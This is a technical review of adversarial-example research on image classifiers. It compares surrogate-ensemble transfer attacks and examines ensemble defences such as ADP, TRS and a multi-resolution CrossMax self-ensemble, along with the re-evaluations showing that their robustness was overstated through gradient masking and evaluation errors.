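Attacks on the transformers succeeded more than twice as often with four surrogates as with one. Changing how the attack combined the four made almost no difference, except for CWA, which lowered the success rate. AdaEA, SMER and SVRE all finished within a point of plain averaging on the nine other models, and 1,000 images are too few to rank methods that close. Wang's group cite these four attacks when they conclude that methods with adaptive weights or gradient corrections outperform equal-weight averaging, but their table does not support that conclusion.

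Extra surrogates also did little against two of the defences. Against the adversarially trained model, plain averaging succeeded on 43.4% of images, compared with 40.6% for MI-FGSM with one surrogate. Against randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies noisy copies of the image, the rates were 31.4% and 27.4%. Some of those images may have been misclassified before any attack. Including these defences also brings the methods' overall averages closer together, because the success rates against them barely change from one method to another.

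CWA's low score is consistent with earlier results from Chen's group, in which it did worse than MI-FGSM on transformers when none of the surrogates were adversarially trained. The benchmark had no adversarially trained surrogates either. CWA may also have had an optimisation gap, since it fooled ResNet-50 only 87.1% of the time even though ResNet-50 was a surrogate.

MBA, which clearly performed best, changes the surrogates themselves. It fine-tunes a network once to estimate a distribution over its possible weights, then attacks several models drawn from that distribution. Ghost Networks and LGV also make several models from one network, but they fooled Inception-v3 only 51.6% and 80.6% of the time, while plain averaging reached 99.5%. These lower rates suggest that both attacks used variants of ResNet-50 rather than all four surrogates, which would make the comparison with the four-network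 attacks uneven.

### Why the gains shrink

Zou's group also tested MI-FGSM with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, so their results can be compared directly with the benchmark's. Over their 17 targets, AdaEA beat plain averaging by 6.1 points and SMER beat it by 14.7. In the benchmark, AdaEA beat plain averaging by 0.4 points, while SMER did 0.5 points worse than averaging.

The most obvious difference between the two tests is their surrogates. Zou's group used two transformers and two convolutional networks, while the benchmark used four convolutional networks. When surrogates behave alike, an adaptive method has little to correct. The group's I-FGSM results fit this explanation, since SMER beat AdaEA on transformers with the mixed ensemble (32.6% against 30.8%) but fell behind it with convolutional surrogates alone (9.8% against 11.3%). The benchmark's near-ties therefore do not rule out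 real gains for mixed ensembles, but they suggest that the gains depend on the ensemble and that the methods may not improve every attack.

The baseline may also be weaker in a mixed ensemble. Zou's group says its plain attack averages the surrogates' predictions. Averaging predictions concentrates the attack on models that are already fooled, and this imbalance should be worse when some surrogates are fooled much sooner than others. Adaptive weights would then be correcting a problem that averaging logits might avoid without them.

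A small change to the base attack can matter more than the combination rule. In the NAMEA experiments, random resizing and padding raised plain averaging from 39.3% to 50.0% on transformers without computing more gradients. SMER reached 48.4% without resizing and padding. In the benchmark, the transformation attack OPS averaged 87.7% using ResNet-50 alone, while plain averaging of four networks reached 52.2% on the same nine models. Using more surrogates can also help a great deal. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, going from four to 20 added about 20 points to a plain attack.

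The methods also use different amounts of computation. NAMEA computes about 320 gradients per image, not counting the work for the attention maps, while plain averaging over four surrogates computes 40. SMER took 23 times as long as plain averaging, and NAMEA 30 times as long. NAMEA's lead over SMER therefore comes from a fairer comparison than its lead over AdaEA, which ran nine times faster than NAMEA. Zou's group did not test whether plain averaging would match NAMEA if it used the extra gradients on transformed copies of the image.

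Finally, some published gains are wrong. An appendix to the NAMEA paper reports results under two base attacks, one of which adds random resizing to the other. On convolutional networks, the results for five rival attacks are identical under both, while NAMEA's own results change from 61.5% to 78.3%. The five rows were almost certainly copied by mistake, and they give NAMEA a lead of 26.5 points over SMER. On transformers, where the rivals' results differ between base attacks as expected, NAMEA's lead over SMER with the same base attack is 5.1 points.

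## Ensembles trained so that attacks do not pass between members

A defender can try to train an ensemble so that no small change to an image fools several members at once. The rest can then outvote whichever member the attacker fools. Ordinary networks offer little of this protection, but two training methods try to provide it. ADP makes the members' predictions more varied. TRS makes their gradients less alike and, unusually for a defence of this kind, also makes their loss surfaces smoother.

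### Disagreement about the wrong classes

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposes adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training, which rewards ensemble members for differing in how they spread probability over the wrong classes. It does not reward disagreement about the true class, because that would lower accuracy: all members should give a training image its correct class.

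For each member, list its probabilities for the wrong classes and scale the list to a Euclidean length of 1. With these lists as the columns of a matrix $M$, the ensemble diversity is

$$ED = \det(M^\top M)$$

This is the squared volume that the columns span. It is 0 if two members spread their probability in the same proportions, and 1 if no wrong class gets probability from more than one member. Training minimises the sum of the members' cross-entropy losses minus

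$$\alpha\, H(F) + \beta \log ED$$

where $F$ is the ensemble's averaged prediction and $H$ is its entropy, which is high when the probability is widely spread. The entropy term is necessary because without it the best solution gives the true class a probability of 1 and leaves nothing to spread. With it, the members stay less than certain, much as they do under label smoothing, a common training technique.

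The CIFAR-10 experiments used three ResNet-20s, ten classes and $\alpha = 2$. For these values, the formula that Pang's group derived gives an optimal probability of about 0.59 for the true class. At this optimum, each network assigns about 0.14 to each of three wrong classes, and no two networks share a wrong class.

Suppose an attack makes each of three networks give a probability of 0.6 to a wrong class and 0.3 to the true one. If the wrong class is the same for all three, the ensemble predicts it, by 0.6 to 0.3. If it is different for each, no wrong class averages much more than 0.2, so the ensemble is correct even though every member is wrong. But a stronger attack that lowers the true class to 0.1 and raises each network's wrong class to 0.8 fools the ensemble in both cases, because a third of 0.8 is about 0.27. ADP also shapes predictions at the training images, and does not directly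 control which wrong class a network predicts after an attacker alters the image.

Pang's group measured transfer between members by making adversarial CIFAR-10 examples on each network and testing them on the other two. They used PGD and MI-FGSM with a budget of 0.05 on the 0–1 pixel scale (about 13 colour levels), and reported that ADP training substantially reduced transfer of both untargeted and targeted attacks. The ensemble as a whole also looked more robust. Its accuracy against ten steps of PGD with a budget of 0.01 rose from 23.4% with ordinary training to 48.4% with ADP. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed.

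The entropy term alone accounted for about four fifths of that gain, raising accuracy from 23.4% to 43.2%, compared with 48.4% when the diversity term was added. Diversity may still have mattered, since the entropy term itself makes the members more diverse, as Pang and colleagues point out. But it may also be that a short attack was just less effective against less confident networks.

An ensemble can also be vulnerable even when attacks do not transfer between its members. Suppose three linear models have perpendicular gradients of length 1, and each fails once its loss has risen by 1. A change of length 1 along one model's gradient fools that model and leaves the other two models' losses unchanged, so the attack does not transfer. But a change of length $\sqrt 3$ (about 1.73) that combines the three gradients equally fools all three. Transfer between members measures how well an attack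 made on one member fools the others, whereas a real attacker can target the whole ensemble. In this example, making the gradients perpendicular instead of identical increases the distortion needed to fool every member by a factor of $\sqrt 3$, or $\sqrt K$ for $K$ members.

### How ADP went from 48% to zero

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-evaluated ADP in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), using the trained networks that Pang's group had released. Nothing in ADP's training loss seemed likely to cause gradient masking, so they expected ordinary gradient attacks to work if run properly. They suspected that the published attacks had stopped too early, because ten steps are rarely enough to converge.

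One of their clues was that ADP appeared to beat an adversarially trained model at a budget of 0.02, by 30.4% to 27.8%. That comparison mixes two attacks. The 30.4% is ADP's accuracy under PGD, for which Pang's group reported 32.8% with adversarial training, while the 27.8% comes from I-FGSM, under which ADP had 31.0%. The clue therefore holds for I-FGSM but not for PGD. The suspicion itself turned out to be right, as accuracy at a budget of 0.01 shows:

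| Attack on the ADP ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD as published, ten steps | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, repeated three times | 7% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

The published step size explains much of the result. Each of the ten steps was a tenth of the budget, so together they could not move a pixel value by more than the budget. PGD starts from a random point, so some values start further than that from the edge of the budget the attack moves them toward, and can't reach it even if every step goes the right way. I-FGSM avoids this problem by starting from the original image, but it still left 46.6% accuracy, presumably because changes in the gradient's sign kept many values from reaching the edge.

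Running PGD for more than about 250 steps didn't help, and the last few images needed a different method, the Brendel & Bethge attack. It starts from a heavily distorted image that the classifier already gets wrong, then follows the boundary between right and wrong answers back towards the original. The loss surface near the original seems to have obstructed PGD for those images, but they were a small minority, and starting from a misclassified image avoided the obstruction.

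ADP's reported robustness was an optimisation gap, in the sense used for surrogates. Every image tested had an adversarial example, but a short attack missed almost half of them. ADP did make attacks need more computation, since three runs of 250 steps take 75 times as many gradients as one run of ten, but this is still practical on small images.

### Bounds on transfer between two models

TRS (Transferability Reduced Smooth training) is the ensemble defence that Chen's group cited in the dispute about variance and flatness. Yang and colleagues' *TRS* paper (2021) begins with bounds on the probability that an example made on a model $\mathcal F$ also fools a model $\mathcal G$. The bounds apply only to images that both models originally classify correctly, and a targeted attack counts as transferring only if both models choose the target label for the altered image.

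Four quantities matter:

- the budget $\epsilon$, here a cap on the Euclidean length of the change;
- the largest gradient length $B$ that either model has at any input;
- the highest cosine $\overline S$ and the lowest cosine $\underline S$ between the two models' gradients at any input;
- the smoothness constant $\beta$, which limits how fast a gradient can change, so that moving the image a distance $d$ changes it by at most $\beta d$.

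A smaller $\beta$ means a smoother surface. The upper bound is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_{\mathcal F} + \xi_{\mathcal G}}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{(1+\overline S)/2}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

where $\xi_{\mathcal F}$ and $\xi_{\mathcal G}$ are the models' average losses on unaltered images and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model gives the target label on any unaltered image. The bound applies only if the denominator is positive.

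The square root comes from the half-angle formula for cosine. Any change to the image forms an angle with at least one of two models' gradients that is at least half the angle between those gradients. If the cosine between the gradients is at most $S$, a change of length at most $\epsilon$ therefore affects that gradient's model by at most $\epsilon\sqrt{(1+S)/2}$ per unit of gradient length. The square root is 1 for parallel gradients and 0.71 for perpendicular ones.

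The bound depends only weakly on gradient similarity. Going from parallel to perpendicular gradients lowers the factor in brackets from 2 to 1.71. If the average losses add up to 0.5, $\ell_{\min}$ is 5, $\epsilon B$ is 1 and $\beta\epsilon^2$ is 0.5, the limit on transfer is 20% for parallel gradients and 18% for perpendicular ones. Halving the gradient length while keeping the gradients parallel would lower the limit to 14%. Doubling $\beta$ with perpendicular gradients would raise it to 22%, which is higher than for parallel gradients on the smoother surface.

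These numbers are favorable to the theorem. $B$, $\beta$ and $\ell_{\min}$ are all worst-case values, and for an ordinary network the denominator could easily be negative.

The lower bound also involves the attack's failure rate $a$ on $\mathcal F$ and the models' error rates $\eta_{\mathcal F}$ and $\eta_{\mathcal G}$ on unaltered images:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-a) - (\eta_{\mathcal F}+\eta_{\mathcal G}) - \frac{\epsilon(1+a)+c_{\mathcal F}(1-a)}{c_{\mathcal G}+\epsilon} - \frac{\epsilon(1-a)}{c_{\mathcal G}+\epsilon}\sqrt{2-2\underline S}$$

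For each model, let $m(x)$ be the lowest loss of any label at the altered image minus the target label's loss at the original image $x$. Then $c_{\mathcal F}$ is the largest ratio, over all images, of $m(x)+\beta\epsilon^2/2$ to the length of $\mathcal F$'s gradient, and $c_{\mathcal G}$ is the smallest ratio of $m(x)-\beta\epsilon^2/2$ to the length of $\mathcal G$'s gradient.

Yang's group concluded from this bound that more similar gradients guarantee more transfer, and that the guarantee weakens as the models become rougher. They are right about the direction, but the bound is usually too low to guarantee any transfer. Even if $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$ are the same model, so that every successful example transfers, the bound is zero or negative. This is because $c_{\mathcal G}$ cannot exceed $c_{\mathcal F}$ in that case, which makes the first fraction at least $1-a$ (given that $c_{\mathcal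 G}+\epsilon$ is positive, as the proof requires). The bound can be positive only when the target is easier to fool than the surrogate, in the sense that $c_{\mathcal G}$ exceeds $c_{\mathcal F}$.

### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

An example shows the role of smoothness more clearly than the bounds do. Suppose an image has two pixel values, and two models have losses that both rise with the first value at a slope of 1. Each loss also has a sawtooth ripple in the second value, with a slope that alternates between 1 and −1. One model's ripple rises where the other's falls. At almost every point, one gradient is $(1,1)$ and the other is $(1,-1)$, so their dot product is zero and the models are as different as possible by TRS's measure of gradient similarity.

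The two models are nearly identical. If the teeth are 0.005 high, the two losses never differ by more than 0.005, and increasing the first pixel value by 1 raises both losses by exactly 1. An attacker who averages the gradient over a neighbourhood gets $(1,0)$ from either model, and the adversarial examples made with it transfer completely between the two.

This is possible only because the gradients turn so sharply. A slope of 1 produces a height of only 0.005 if it reverses every 0.005, which requires a very large $\beta$. On a smooth surface, gradients that are perpendicular at the image stay nearly perpendicular for some distance around it, so the two losses respond to different changes. Yanpei Liu's group measured near-zero cosines between the gradients of ordinary ImageNet networks, yet untargeted examples still transferred between them, which suggests that real networks are closer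 to the sawtooth case.

Even for smooth models, perpendicular gradients are a limited defence. In the linear example, they weaken the attack by only a factor of $\sqrt K$. Opposed gradients would be better, because changes in the members' losses could then cancel. GAL, an earlier defence, encourages opposed gradients by minimising the ordinary cosine between them. Yang and colleagues rejected this approach because two models with exactly opposed gradients contradict each other around the image. They instead penalised the absolute value of the cosine, which is lowest when the gradients are perpendicular.

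### Training for smoothness

For each pair of members, the TRS penalty on a training image is

$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(\nabla_x\ell_{\mathcal F},\,\nabla_x\ell_{\mathcal G})\big| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty \le \delta}\Big(\|\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_{\mathcal F}\|_2 + \|\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_{\mathcal G}\|_2\Big)$$

The weights $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_b$ balance the two parts. Training minimises the members' average cross-entropy plus the average of this penalty over all pairs. To find the maximum, training takes six PGD steps towards the point near the image where the gradients are longest, then penalises their length there. The search radius $\delta$ grows during training.

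The second part penalises the length of the gradients, not how fast they change. A steep linear model, for example, would be penalised heavily even though it is perfectly smooth. Yang's group justify the substitution by arguing that limiting gradient length also limits $\beta$ in common neural networks. In any case, shorter gradients directly lower $B$ and make each member harder to fool on its own.

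They compared TRS with AdaBoost, GradientBoost, CKAE, GAL, DVERGE and ADP ensembles. AdaBoost and GradientBoost train members in sequence, each concentrating on what the earlier ones got wrong. CKAE penalises similarity between the members' gradients over a batch of images, GAL penalises the cosine similarity between those gradients, and DVERGE trains each member on images altered to exploit another member's weaknesses. They tested the ensembles against eight white-box attacks: FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM, two versions of PGD that adapt their own step size, and two attacks that minimise distortion without a fixed budget. The iterative attacks with a fixed step size took 50 steps, each a fifth of the budget, and PGD used five random starts.

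The table gives accuracy on altered images, with budgets on the 0–1 scale. The last three rows are versions of TRS.

| Ensemble | MNIST, FGSM 0.1 | MNIST, PGD 0.15 | CIFAR-10, FGSM 0.02 | CIFAR-10, PGD 0.01 | CIFAR-10, PGD 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 70.2% | 0.0% | 28.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| GradientBoost | 73.2% | 0.0% | 30.4% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| CKAE | 72.6% | 0.5% | 34.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
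| ADP | 71.7% | 1.0% | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 35.7% | 0.6% | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 95.8% | 28.8% | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Cosine penalty only | 66.2% | 0.0% | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient length penalised only at the image | 91.2% | 30.2% | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Full TRS | 95.6% | 85.1% | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The results for the cosine penalty alone bear directly on the claim that complex surfaces protect ensembles. Without the smoothing term, the members' gradients disagreed by design, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM was 56.1%, higher than with full TRS. PGD with half the budget reduced accuracy to zero, below even the boosted ensembles. A single-step attack fails on a surface where the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby, but recomputing the gradient was enough to overcome this. Adding the smoothing term lowered accuracy by 12 points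 against FGSM and raised it by 50 points against PGD.

Both parts of the penalty contributed to TRS's robustness, and according to Yang's group the smoothing term contributed slightly more. They describe TRS as slightly less robust than DVERGE against FGSM at small budgets, but the gap on CIFAR-10 was almost 20 points. This gap matters little because an attacker would not choose FGSM.

In effect, the same experiments re-evaluate ADP again. Its accuracy against PGD at a budget of 0.01 was 9.0%, close to what Tramèr's group found before they used a different attack. Yang and colleagues repeated the test of transfer between members with 50 steps of PGD and found low transfer only within DVERGE and TRS. If the original ADP test used ten steps, as the rest of that paper did, some of the examples may have failed to transfer simply because they were weak.

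It is harder to say how far to trust the TRS figures, because they come from the group that proposed it. Their evaluation is much more thorough than ADP's was. With perturbations of up to 0.15 on MNIST, one of the self-adjusting attacks left 82.8% accuracy, only slightly below PGD's 85.1%, and the group report that TRS stayed robust as they raised the number of steps. But all eight attacks follow gradients from at or near the original image, and five are closely related. Tramèr's group warned against relying on such similar attacks, and finally defeated ADP with one that starts from a misclassified image. The perturbations tested on TRS are also small, and at 0.02, or about five colour levels, it got 85% of CIFAR-10 images wrong.

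TRS is also slow to train. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 1,292 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 350 for DVERGE and 33 for ADP.

### Other ways to make members differ

Ensembles other than ADP also failed. Tramèr and colleagues attacked two more, one of which sought diversity by training each network to split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in a different way. The networks' answers together formed a code word, and the ensemble chose the class whose code word matched best. A few wrong answers should then do no harm, as in an error-correcting code.

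Its creators reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure should have raised suspicion, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every pixel the same mid-grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. The high figures came from numerically unstable operations in the code that combined the networks, so they were not evidence about diversity. Tramèr's group removed these operations, changed the loss and targeted each wrong class in turn from several starting points, which brought accuracy at 0.031 below 5%.

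The other ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among one ordinary network and two that store their weights and activations with very few bits. Running 100 steps of PGD on the three networks' averaged probabilities, with perturbations of up to 0.031, reduced its accuracy to 1.5%. The attack worked even though averaging suits a majority vote poorly, since an attacker needs to fool only two of the three networks.

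Attacks can also pass between members trained on different images. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) studied a defence that trains each member on images transformed in a particular way. When the transformations were reversible, such as flips, shifts and rotations, PGD examples transferred between members 59.7% of the time on average, and examples made on one member cut the whole ensemble's accuracy to 32.6%. Ensembles built on irreversible transformations, such as compression or filtering, kept an accuracy of about 50%, and adding members made little difference. Liao's group concluded that the limited robustness came mainly from the irreversible transformations, not from combining many models. However, the attacker could not carry changes back through those transformations to the original image, so part of the 50% may reflect a weaker attack.

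### When disagreement helps the attacker

Diverse surrogates can help an attacker, yet defenders also want diverse members in their ensembles. These aims are compatible because the attacker needs something different in each case.

The earlier calculation used four models whose gradients had a cosine of 0.02 between every pair. A step along their combined gradient worked about half as well on each of the four as a step along that model's own gradient, but twice as well on a fifth model as a step along just one of the four gradients. The first effect helps a defended ensemble, because the attacker has to fool the ensemble's own members. When the four models are surrogates, the attacker makes less progress on each of them but more on the fifth model, which is the target.

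*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) suggests that ADP's diversity could weaken attacks made on a synthetic copy of the defence. Geometry gives only slight support for the idea that diverse members resist examples made on other models. If three members have perpendicular gradients, an outside model's gradient cannot have a cosine above 0.58 with all three. But the cosines between ordinary networks' gradients are so far below this limit that it would hardly ever restrict an attack.

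Yang's group tested attacks from outside models, using ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight networks as surrogates. They made 18 examples per image by combining the three ensembles with two losses and three random starts, and counted the defence as beaten on an image if any of the 18 succeeded. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.06, about 15 colour levels, TRS kept over 25% accuracy, while every other defence, including ADP, fell below 6%. Direct attacks were much stronger, reducing TRS to 15.1% accuracy at a third of the budget, which is also a good sign that gradient masking does not explain its results.

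The members of a TRS ensemble might make good surrogates. They are smooth, which tended to improve transfer from a single network, and the differences between their gradients are not just noise. To test this, one could make adversarial examples on a TRS ensemble and on an ordinary ensemble of the same size, then try both sets on a separately trained network.

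## A multi-resolution ensemble whose robustness was overstated

ADP lost its apparent robustness once other researchers attacked it for longer. Something similar happened to the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), except that the attack that defeated it also contained a mistake. The paper claimed robustness close to or above the best published results without training on adversarial examples. Its ensemble can be built from a single network, because the members are predictions from different layers.

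### Four resolutions and many layers

The defence makes four versions of each CIFAR image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels on a side, and enlarges them to a common size. It adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The network receives all four as a single image with 12 colour channels instead of three. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the human eye, which makes constant small movements and sees an object at many resolutions.

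They then trained a linear classifier on each intermediate layer of a ResNet-152. When they attacked the network's final output, most of the earlier layers still gave the right class. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mainly fooled other layers in the same part of the network. A vote among the layers can therefore correct a fooled final output, at least when the attacker doesn't know about the vote. An attacker who does know can target all the layers together, as with any other ensemble.

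### A voting rule based on an auction

If the ensemble averaged its members' logits, an attacker could win by driving one member's logit for a wrong class extremely high. The defence instead uses a rule called CrossMax. Let $z_{n,c}$ be predictor $n$'s logit for class $c$. The rule computes

$$a_{n,c} = z_{n,c} - \max_{c'} z_{n,c'}, \qquad b_{n,c} = a_{n,c} - \max_{n'} a_{n',c}, \qquad Y_c = \operatorname{median}_n\, b_{n,c}$$

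and chooses the class with the highest $Y_c$. The first subtraction gives each predictor's favourite class a score of 0 and every other class a negative score. The second raises or leaves the scores for each class so that the highest is 0. When the predictors are layers of one network, the third-highest score replaces the median, because early layers are less accurate. The inspiration was the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders have no reason to misstate what the item is worth to them.

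Suppose an attack on a picture of a dog has fooled one of three predictors:

| | Dog | Car | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Predictor 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Predictor 3 (fooled) | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Average logit | 2.3 | 7.7 | 0 |
| CrossMax score | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Averaging predicts a car, but CrossMax still predicts a dog.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tried CrossMax on ten ordinary ResNet-18s with no other defence. Under attacks with a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the ensemble kept 4% accuracy with a plain median and 22% with CrossMax. Both of CrossMax's subtractions were necessary, and reversing their order reduced accuracy to 0%.

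### The reported results

The main tests used a budget of 8/255 and the version of AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, designed for classifiers that use randomness. In the table, a self-ensemble is one multi-resolution network that combines its layers' predictions using CrossMax, and the strongest models combine three self-ensembles.

| Model | Unaltered images | Headline accuracy under attack | Accuracy listed after both attacks |
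|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one self-ensemble (ResNet-18) | 76.9% | 64.1% | 44.5% |
| CIFAR-10, three self-ensembles (ResNet-152) | 90.2% | 71.9% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100, one self-ensemble (ResNet-152) | 65.7% | 46.3% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100, three self-ensembles (ResNet-152) | 67.7% | 48.2% | 37.3% |

The best adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100. Adding light adversarial training to the new defence raised its reported scores to 78.1% and 51.3%. In a blog post, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, Fort estimated that the defence needed 100 to 1,000 times less computation. He presented adversarial robustness as a smaller version of the problem of getting AI systems to share human values.

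The last two columns of the table differ a good deal, probably because of the randomness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe the headline figure as the accuracy when the attacked images go back into the network. An attack may fool the network with one draw of the noise but fail with the next. AutoAttack normally counts an image as lost once any of its attacks succeeds. By that count, the network goes from five points ahead of the best CIFAR-100 model to five points behind it. Neither count is ideal, because a single success may be luck, but one success is enough for an attacker who can submit an image repeatedly.

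The CIFAR-10 headline also comes from only 128 images, so its standard error is about four points.

The defence's creators also argued from what they called the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which says that a model is robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that make sense to a person. With a budget of up to 128/255, their attacks on the defended model turned a pear into two apples and a cloud into a mountain by adding snow to it. The same procedure drew recognisable objects when it started from a plain grey image. Attacks on ordinary networks usually produce something that looks like noise.

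But the same paper contains evidence against this argument. Attacking seven ordinary classifiers with noise, random shifts and changes at many resolutions also produced recognisable images, and nobody claims that those classifiers are robust. The new defence has the noise, shifts and resolutions built in, so attacks on it should produce recognisable images whether or not it is robust. A recognisable change at 128/255 also does not rule out an unrecognisable one that works at 8/255.

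### How the defence misled gradient attacks

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) re-evaluated the defence and attributed its apparent robustness to severe gradient masking, caused by the defence's randomness and the way it combines predictions.

During training, the random noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the 0–1 pixel scale, or about 51 colour levels, while the attack budget was 8 levels. The attack computes a gradient for one draw of the noise, and the network then classifies the image with another. AutoAttack's version for random classifiers averages the gradient over several draws, but an average over too few can still be mostly noise.

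The trouble with CrossMax follows from its formula. Go back to the three predictors before the attack, when predictor 3 had logits of 5 for dog, 0 for car and 1 for cat. All three favour dog, so dog has a CrossMax score of exactly 0, and no small change to the image alters that score. Its gradient is zero. The score for car is

$$Y_{\text{car}} = (1-4) - (2-3) = -2$$

where the first bracket comes from predictor 1 and the second from predictor 2. To raise this score, a gradient attack moves predictor 1 towards car and moves predictor 2 *back towards dog*, although predictor 2 was the closest to being fooled. Predictor 3 has no influence at all.

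CrossMax scores cannot exceed 0, so as long as most predictors favour dog, car can at best tie with it. If predictors 1 and 2 both prefer dog to car by two units, car already ties with dog. The attack can therefore reach the highest available loss without fooling a single predictor. The predictors that determine each score also change as the image changes, which makes the gradient jump. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this last effect and compared it to a game of cat and mouse. They thought CrossMax was very likely not masking gradients, citing their tests of different versions of the rule. But those tests compared accuracy under gradient attacks, which masking would also raise.

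Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found a surface too irregular for ordinary gradient attacks.

### Recovering a usable gradient

The re-evaluation used standard adaptive techniques, which can address the two sources of masking separately. To handle randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. To get around an awkward voting rule, the attacker can compute gradients through a smoother rule, such as an average, and then test the finished image on the real defence.

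A smoother rule is a reasonable substitute for CrossMax because the two agree when every predictor favours the same wrong class. If more than half of the predictors give the same wrong class their highest logit, the median version of CrossMax chooses that class (ties aside). If every predictor does so, the third-highest version chooses it too. An attacker can therefore ignore the CrossMax score and push all the predictors towards one wrong class.

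With a budget of 8/255, the corrected re-evaluation gives these results:

| Dataset | Accuracy under the original evaluation | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 14% |

About four fifths of the apparent robustness on CIFAR-10 disappeared, and about seven tenths on CIFAR-100. Most of the images that had seemed safe had an adversarial example within the budget that the first attack missed. The loss surface was hard for one optimiser to search, which is a much weaker property than robustness. The remaining 11% and 14% are upper limits, because a better attack might lower them further.

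### The mistake in the first version

The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, reported that accuracy fell almost to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explained why that result was wrong. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's output. The code kept each image within 8/255 of that round's starting image instead of the original, so the total change grew to 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. It could reach 160/255, more than enough to turn any image uniformly grey.

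Fort found the error while trying to reproduce the attack. Jie Zhang, the first author, accepted his account in December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later. Tramèr had also led the re-evaluation of ADP, so experience alone evidently doesn't prevent this kind of bug. One line of code comparing the finished image with the original would have caught it.

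Fort also objected that the attack targeted a quick demonstration version of the defence. He built a stronger one, using 54 layers of a ResNet-152, and reported a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 under adaptive attacks that stayed within the budget. This is higher than 14%, but less than half of the original headline figure and well below the 42.7% of the best adversarially trained model. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to call such a defence robust, and less about the numbers. Fort calls its robustness "non-trivial", which is fair, since an undefended network usually has none.

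His other argument is that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the model. At a lecture, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of classes. Most people mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the model had. Attacks on tiny CIFAR images may well fool people too, and this is a reasonable complaint about the benchmark, but two selected images cannot show how often it happens. The benchmark also applies the same rule to every other defence, so the argument alone would not improve this one's standing against them.

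A later test by someone outside the dispute was also discouraging. Jabary (2025), in the master's thesis *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, used the released code to build ensembles from the intermediate layers of a ResNet, with noise during training. He found the approach promising but concluded that it could not yet provide robustness without the burden of adversarial training. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, had already found that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Their improved ensembles based on error-correcting codes did better than ordinary ensembles, and adversarial training improved them further.

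### Checks for gradient masking

No single test can distinguish a robust model from one whose adversarial examples are merely hard to find. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) gives the example of Feature Scatter, an adversarial training method. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 67.5% under PGD and 67% under SPSA, which estimates its direction from changes in the loss instead of using gradients. AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 39%, so the agreement between PGD and SPSA did not mean the model was that robust. Feature Scatter also passed the unlimited-budget check, since PGD fooled it every time when the perturbation could be any size.

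A more gradual version of that check did detect the problem. Doubling the budget to 16/255 lowered Feature Scatter's accuracy under PGD by only six points, whereas nine published defences with no sign of masking lost 26 to 34 points.

Gomes also measured the cosine between the changes FGSM and PGD made, since a reliable gradient should lead both attacks in similar directions. It was 0.48 for Feature Scatter and 0.65 to 0.77 for the nine defences. But it was only 0.06 for an undefended ResNet-18, which PGD still fooled on every image. A rough surface doesn't necessarily stop an attack, so a low cosine is only a reason to look more closely.

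| Check | Sign of masking | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| More steps, larger steps and restarts | Accuracy keeps falling | Every run may stop at the same obstacle, as PGD did on the last ADP images |
| More random draws per gradient | Accuracy keeps falling | A voting rule that gives a bad gradient even without noise |
| Gradient-free attack | It beats the gradient attack | With many pixels or a noisy classifier, it may itself be too weak |
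| Transfer from another model or a smoother copy | It beats the direct attack | The surrogate may rely on different features |
| Larger budget | Accuracy barely falls, or stays above zero with no limit | A masked model can still reach zero at a very large budget |
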